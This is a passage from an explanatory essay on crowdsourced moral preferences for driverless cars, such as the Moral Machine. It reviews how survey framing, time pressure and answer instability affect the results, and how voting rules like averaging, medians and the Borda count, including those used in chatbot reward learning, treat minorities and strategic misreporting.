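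In an experiment on which rules people would accept, 102 participants each answered nine dilemmas. Each dilemma let them choose between two possible victims or apply an impartial rule instead. The victims were a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman, and each pair appeared three times, each time with a different rule. Participants chose the impartial option 76.1% of the time when it was staying on course, 67.0% when it was a random choice and 61.1% when it was alternation. No dilemma offered all three rules together, so the percentages measure how often participants preferred each rule to choosing a victim by personal features, not which rule they would choose if offered all three.

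*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* also describes an earlier survey in which participants wanted cars to stay in lane and brake hard by default, whether or not that produced the best result. This is close to the rule Hölzer recommends on technical grounds. The voting-based system could not have learned such a rule because its 23 features do not include whether the car stays on course or swerves. In those features, the choices of a visitor who always let the car drive straight on would look much like random clicks.

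Participants in the 2025 study chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time for gender and 73.5% for status, but only 41.2% for age. Answers about age have varied more with the question than any others:

| What participants could choose besides saving the young or the old | Save the young | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 96.1% | Not offered |
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 22.2% | 77.3% |
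| Decide without considering age (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| A stated rule: stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, 2025) | 58.8% | 41.2% |

Only the first two rows come from a randomized comparison. The others differ in both participants and wording, and a sample of 102 has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, so the last row does not establish that most people want to save the young. It does suggest that support for ignoring age falls when people learn what the car would do instead.

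### Time pressure, perspective and pictures

People's answers also depend on how long they have to decide and whose perspective they take. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) adapted Moral Machine's pictures to show one passenger and one pedestrian, and asked people which of them the car should sacrifice. Among people told to answer within five seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those who had 30 seconds. Participants asked to imagine being the pedestrian sacrificed the pedestrian 22.8% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those asked to imagine being the passenger.

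Most people spared the pedestrian in every condition, so these influences changed only the size of the majority. The effect of time is also less certain than it looks from the figures, because the researchers excluded slow answers from the five-second group and fast answers from the 30-second group. These exclusions removed a quarter of the sample and meant that the researchers were partly comparing quick people with slow ones.

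*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) found a stronger effect of perspective across four experiments. Participants tended to protect themselves even when another outcome would clearly save more lives, although this tendency weakened as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants chose answers to make themselves look good. Awad and colleagues had raised that worry about Bigman and Gray's method, but Mayer and colleagues tested it only for their own questions.

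Moral Machine uses simple drawings. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tested whether more realistic images would change people's judgments. They showed 103 students schematic drawings of traffic scenes and showed 101 others 3D animations of the same scenes. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to the car's decision. In dangerous scenes, the average rating for a pedestrian's moral responsibility was 3.12 with drawings and 3.55 with animations. In less dangerous scenes, the average rating for avoiding damage to the car was 3.81 with drawings and about 3.1 with animations.

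The researchers conclude that animation made people more concerned with preventing harm. But they studied the two groups about a year apart and did not assign people to them at random. The animations also differed from the drawings in colour, depth and detail. The study gives a reason to test Moral Machine's drawings against something more lifelike, but it can't show how the visitors' choices would change, because its participants rated considerations rather than choosing victims.

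### Asking the same person again

Moral Machine also relies on people giving the same answers next week as they would today. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* with questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their two studies had 30 and 82 participants, who answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognize the questions.

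People rarely changed their answers on cases where nearly everyone agreed. In the larger study, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on these cases, but only about 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. If each answer is independent, someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice. People were less consistent on questions they found difficult or took longer to answer.

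Boerstler and colleagues studied kidney allocation rather than driving, but they cite similar results for trolley-style dilemmas, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answers. The voting-based system can tolerate some of these changes, because random changes of mind, like random slips, should mostly cancel out in the average.

Time pressure and question format are more serious problems for the average, because they can push many people's answers in the same direction. Researchers can detect these effects by asking similar groups in different ways, as Bigman and Gray did, and can find out whether people change their answers by asking them the same question twice. The Moral Machine data allow little testing of either kind, because every visitor faced a forced choice and almost nobody saw the same dilemma again.

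## What mathematics shows about averaging, and how proponents have revised the method

Better survey questions would not remove every problem, because the software still has to combine the answers. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed that averaging people's preference vectors can shortchange a minority and reward people for giving false answers, even if every visitor to Moral Machine had answered thoughtfully and the software had learned every vector without error.

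### What an honest minority gets

Feffer and colleagues imagine a population of two groups. Everyone in the majority has the same preference vector, and everyone in the minority shares a different one. The minority's share of the population, α, is below one half. Both vectors have length 1, so they differ only in direction.

The angle between the two vectors measures how often the groups disagree. If the difference between two alternatives is equally likely to point in any direction, groups whose vectors are φ degrees apart disagree on a fraction φ/180 of all choices. At 90 degrees, for example, they disagree half the time. The averaged vector lies between the two, at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

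tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

The averaged model therefore departs from the majority's view on ψ/180 of all choices, and the minority wins each of these disputes. The two groups disagree on φ/180 of all choices, so the minority wins ψ/φ of their disputes.

Take a minority of 30% whose vector is at 90 degrees to the majority's. Then tan ψ = 0.3/0.7, so ψ is about 23 degrees, and the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. The same calculation at other angles gives these results:

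| Angle between the groups' vectors | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

A minority that mostly agrees with everyone else gets almost exactly its proportional share. As the groups' preferences diverge, the minority has more to lose but its share falls, because vectors that point in nearly opposite directions largely cancel out and the majority's greater numbers determine what remains.

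But if each dilemma were decided by a separate majority vote, this minority would lose every dispute to the other 70%. Averaging honestly reported preferences gives minorities more influence than majority rule does, and the complaint is only that this influence is less than proportional. It is also debatable whether a minority always deserves a proportional share. If the minority's view were that homeless people matter less, few critics of the voting-based system would want cars to act on it in 30% of disputes.

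### What false answers can achieve

Averaging encourages strategic reporting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Three people rate a chatbot's reply from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. Her honest rating would make the average 5, but a 0 would lower it to 4, which is closer to the 3 she thinks is right.

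With preference vectors, the majority can gain much more from misreporting than the minority can. In the 90-degree case, the minority's vector pulls the average sideways with a weight of 0.3. The majority can cancel that pull by reporting a vector tilted away from the minority's by an angle t, where 0.7 sin t = 0.3, so t is about 25 degrees. The average then points exactly where the majority wanted, and the minority's share of disputes drops from 26% to zero. If only the minority lied, it could raise its share from 26% to at most 28%.

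Feffer and colleagues then ask what happens when both groups report strategically. They prove that the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each group makes one definite report and neither could do better by changing its own. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that produces exactly the outcome it wants, so it would change any report that did not.

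An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is below 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and about 138° for a 40% minority. Beyond the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Real populations don't divide into two uniform blocs, and a voter in the minority on age may be in the majority on the number of victims. Feffer and colleagues made the groups uniform to keep the analysis clear. They expect the problems to persist in more varied populations, though the exact percentages would change.

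The fixed length matters more because the voting-based system gives longer vectors more weight. If the minority's vectors in the 90-degree case were twice as long as the majority's, the minority would win about 45% of the disputes, well above its share of the population. And if people could exaggerate their vectors' length as well as direction, the minority could counter the majority's tilt by exaggerating more, so the proof that the majority always wins would no longer work.

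Strategic reporting also requires people to know roughly where the average lies and how large each group is. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members who know this would not need to coordinate, because each would pursue the same goal. They may be right, but one person among 1.3 million can barely move the average and so has little reason to misreport. The voting-based system also used answers collected before it was published, so few respondents could have been trying to manipulate it. The danger is greater for a future official vote, in which an organised campaign could tell its supporters what to answer.

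### Replacing the average

One alternative is to take the median of each weight separately, so that no single voter can gain by lying. In the chatbot example, the median rating is 6 whether the third person reports 3 or 0. But a group acting together can still manipulate the result, and the median does not protect minorities. If there are two groups and the members of each group share the same weights, every median equals the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. The geometric median instead picks the vector with the smallest total distance to the voters' vectors, but a voter can still sometimes gain by lying.

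Random dictatorship picks one person at random and applies that person's preferences to everyone. Nobody has a reason to lie, since anyone's answers might become the rule, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of getting its way. But the rule ignores everyone except the person picked. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, whom Feffer and colleagues cite, doubted that it was suitable for "momentous social decisions". For cars, the timing of the draw also matters. A single draw for the whole fleet would give the minority either everything or nothing. A new draw for each accident would be proportional over time, but two identical accidents could then kill different people.

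Feffer and colleagues also favour discussion alongside voting, and warn that better voting rules alone will not reconcile people with conflicting values. Discussion would answer the objection that clicks don't record people's reasons. But it is hard to organise among 1.3 million strangers in many countries, and if they still disagreed afterwards, someone would need a rule for combining their views.

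### What the system's authors did next

Rahwan, who co-authored the voting-based system, returned to the choice of voting rule in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022). The paper considers two meanings of "better". In the first, one alternative is better than another if at least as many voters prefer it as prefer the other. In the second, it is better if at least as many voters rank it first, at least as many rank it in the top two, and so on down the list. A good voting rule should never elect an alternative without also electing any that are better.

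Several well-known rules, including those named after Kemeny and Dodgson, can fail this test under the first meaning. All rules that award points by position, such as plurality and the Borda count, pass it under the second. The paper's main result is that when a population's preferences put all the alternatives in one consistent order, with no majority cycles, many more rules pass and select the same best alternative. An engineer could then defend a decision by citing the merits of any of these rules.

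The proof partly answers the objection that the designers' choice of rule determines the result, but only where the voters' preferences contain no cycles. It cannot guarantee that a real population meets this condition, and it has no bearing on whether the winning alternative is morally right.

The food-donation project made a bigger change. Noothigattu and colleagues describe it as a collaboration with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that chooses which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, receives each donation. The project replaced the anonymous crowd with a few dozen people who had a stake in the decision: representatives of donors and recipients, volunteers who deliver the food, and the nonprofit's employees. They compared pairs of options, as visitors to Moral Machine do, but according to Feffer and colleagues, the software combined their preferences with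 a Borda count instead of averaging them.

The project avoids several criticisms. The voters know the work, the nonprofit really has to make the decisions, and nobody loses influence for having a short preference vector. It would be hard to copy for cars, because everyone who uses a road has a stake in how cars behave. Strategic reporting could also be a greater risk in a small group, because one voter among a few dozen has real influence and a Borda count does not reliably prevent manipulation.

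Another objection is that even well-informed stakeholders can only choose among the options they are given. A food pantry's representative who is asked which pantry should get the next donation, for example, cannot answer that the neighbourhood needs higher wages instead. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper about software that assigns students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice, and calls for more expressive forms of democratic participation.

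### Chatbots already combine preferences

Much of the recent work by proponents concerns language models, which companies often train by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, software learns a reward model that scores replies to match those comparisons, and the company trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. The usual reward model resembles the voting-based system's model of a voter, but uses a slightly different curve to turn differences in score into probabilities. It also learns one set of scores from everyone's answers together, instead of first modelling each person.

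Conitzer and colleagues point out that when the people disagree, this procedure is already a way of combining preferences, though an opaque one. The choice is then between combining them openly and doing so by accident. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The same rankings produce a different winner under each of three rules. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and recounts. B wins under ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and, if the results form a cycle, drops the narrowest victory.

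Developers can change the voting rule their system follows without noticing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that Procaccia co-wrote, explain that an idealised reward model ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count. Many developers first clean their data by replacing conflicting judgments of a pair with the majority's judgment, which changes the rule to Copeland's count of head-to-head victories. The Borda count favours replies that almost everyone finds acceptable, even bland ones, over replies that a majority likes and a minority strongly dislikes, so changing the rule could affect what a chatbot says on divisive subjects.

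Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation step explicit. A company could ask a jury to rank each set of replies and combine the rankings by a published rule. Or it could model individual evaluators and then combine the predicted ratings of a sample that represents the people the system affects. This would address the complaint about unrepresentative crowds more directly than reweighting the answers of whoever took part. It would not settle Baum's question of who counts as affected, and a published rule can still produce wrong results.

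The argument is strong for chatbots that developers already train on human judgments, but weaker for cars. A manufacturer can program a car to brake in its lane without asking anyone whom it should spare, so there is no hidden vote to make explicit.

### Unanimous voters can still lose

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), again including Procaccia, tested reward learning against two basic requirements. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the software ranks the preferred option higher. Majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the software is able to produce that ranking, it does. They proved that the standard method can violate both requirements when the reward is a weighted sum of features, even if it learns from everyone's complete ranking.

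Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with only one voter to explain how software can overrule a unanimous preference. For illustration, suppose she gives two features the weights 0.5 and 1. Option *a* has features (1, 0), *b* has (0, 0) and *c* has (−0.01, 0.01). Her scores for these options are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so she narrowly prefers *c* to *b*.

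Now suppose the weights must form a vector of length 1. The software fits her answers best overall by scoring *a* far above the other two, so it puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. With weights close to (1, 0), *c* scores about −0.01 and drops below *b*, although the only voter prefers *c* to *b*. When several voters disagree, their conflicting answers restrict the weights in a similar way, even without an explicit limit.

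The voting-based system does better on unanimity. If every voter's learned vector gives one outcome a higher score than another, the average of those vectors does too. But it fails majority consistency, because one voter with a long vector can outweigh two with shorter ones.

Ge and colleagues propose a replacement rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the option with the most head-to-head victories among those that some set of weights could place there. It never ranks an option above another that everyone prefers to it. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing training methods.

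The new rule makes things worse for the minority in Feffer and colleagues' example. When 70% of people share one preference vector, majority consistency requires the software to adopt their ranking in full, so the other 30% lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues call this outcome tyranny of the majority. Addressing the two criticisms of averaging therefore requires opposite changes, and choosing between them requires first deciding whether a majority should always prevail.

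Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is a more flexible formula or a simple neural network of fixed size. They restored unanimity for weighted sums in an idealised setting, where all comparisons have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, but majority consistency could still fail. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead penalised the software for each unanimous or majority preference it got wrong. On a real dataset, this produced 16% fewer violations than the standard method, which is a useful improvement but far from a guarantee.

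### Keeping the disagreement

Another revision replaces the single set of scores with several. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that Procaccia helped to develop. It learns a small collection of reward models whose combined choices match how the population splits. If 30% of people prefer one reply, about 30% of the collection's weight should favour it. A chatbot can then show several answers, let the user choose a perspective, or pick one of the models at random.

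For chatbots, this method answers the objection that averaging drowns out minorities. But a car cannot show its passengers two outcomes and let them choose, and picking a model at random would have the same problem as random dictatorship, because identical accidents could end differently. The method also reproduces whatever views people have, so if 30% of the answers reflect prejudice, about 30% of the weight will too.

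### Giving the public a say before the vote

All these methods begin after someone has decided what to ask. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should have a say throughout development. They want collective decisions about whether to build a system, which data to collect, how to label it, what kind of model to use and what goal to train it for.

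For driverless cars, this would mean first asking people whether software should consider gender and social status, and only then asking them to choose between a doctor and a homeless person. Bigman and Gray's surveys suggest that most would have said no to the first question, and engineers could then have left those features out. Letting people decide this first would answer the criticism that Moral Machine gave visitors no way to reject its categories.

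These revisions would not settle who gets to decide. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights. Someone would have to appoint that council, so the problem Baum raised would remain. Bachmann and colleagues also propose no concrete procedures and report no trials, so it is unknown whether ordinary people would want to take part in so many decisions, or whether companies would accept the results.
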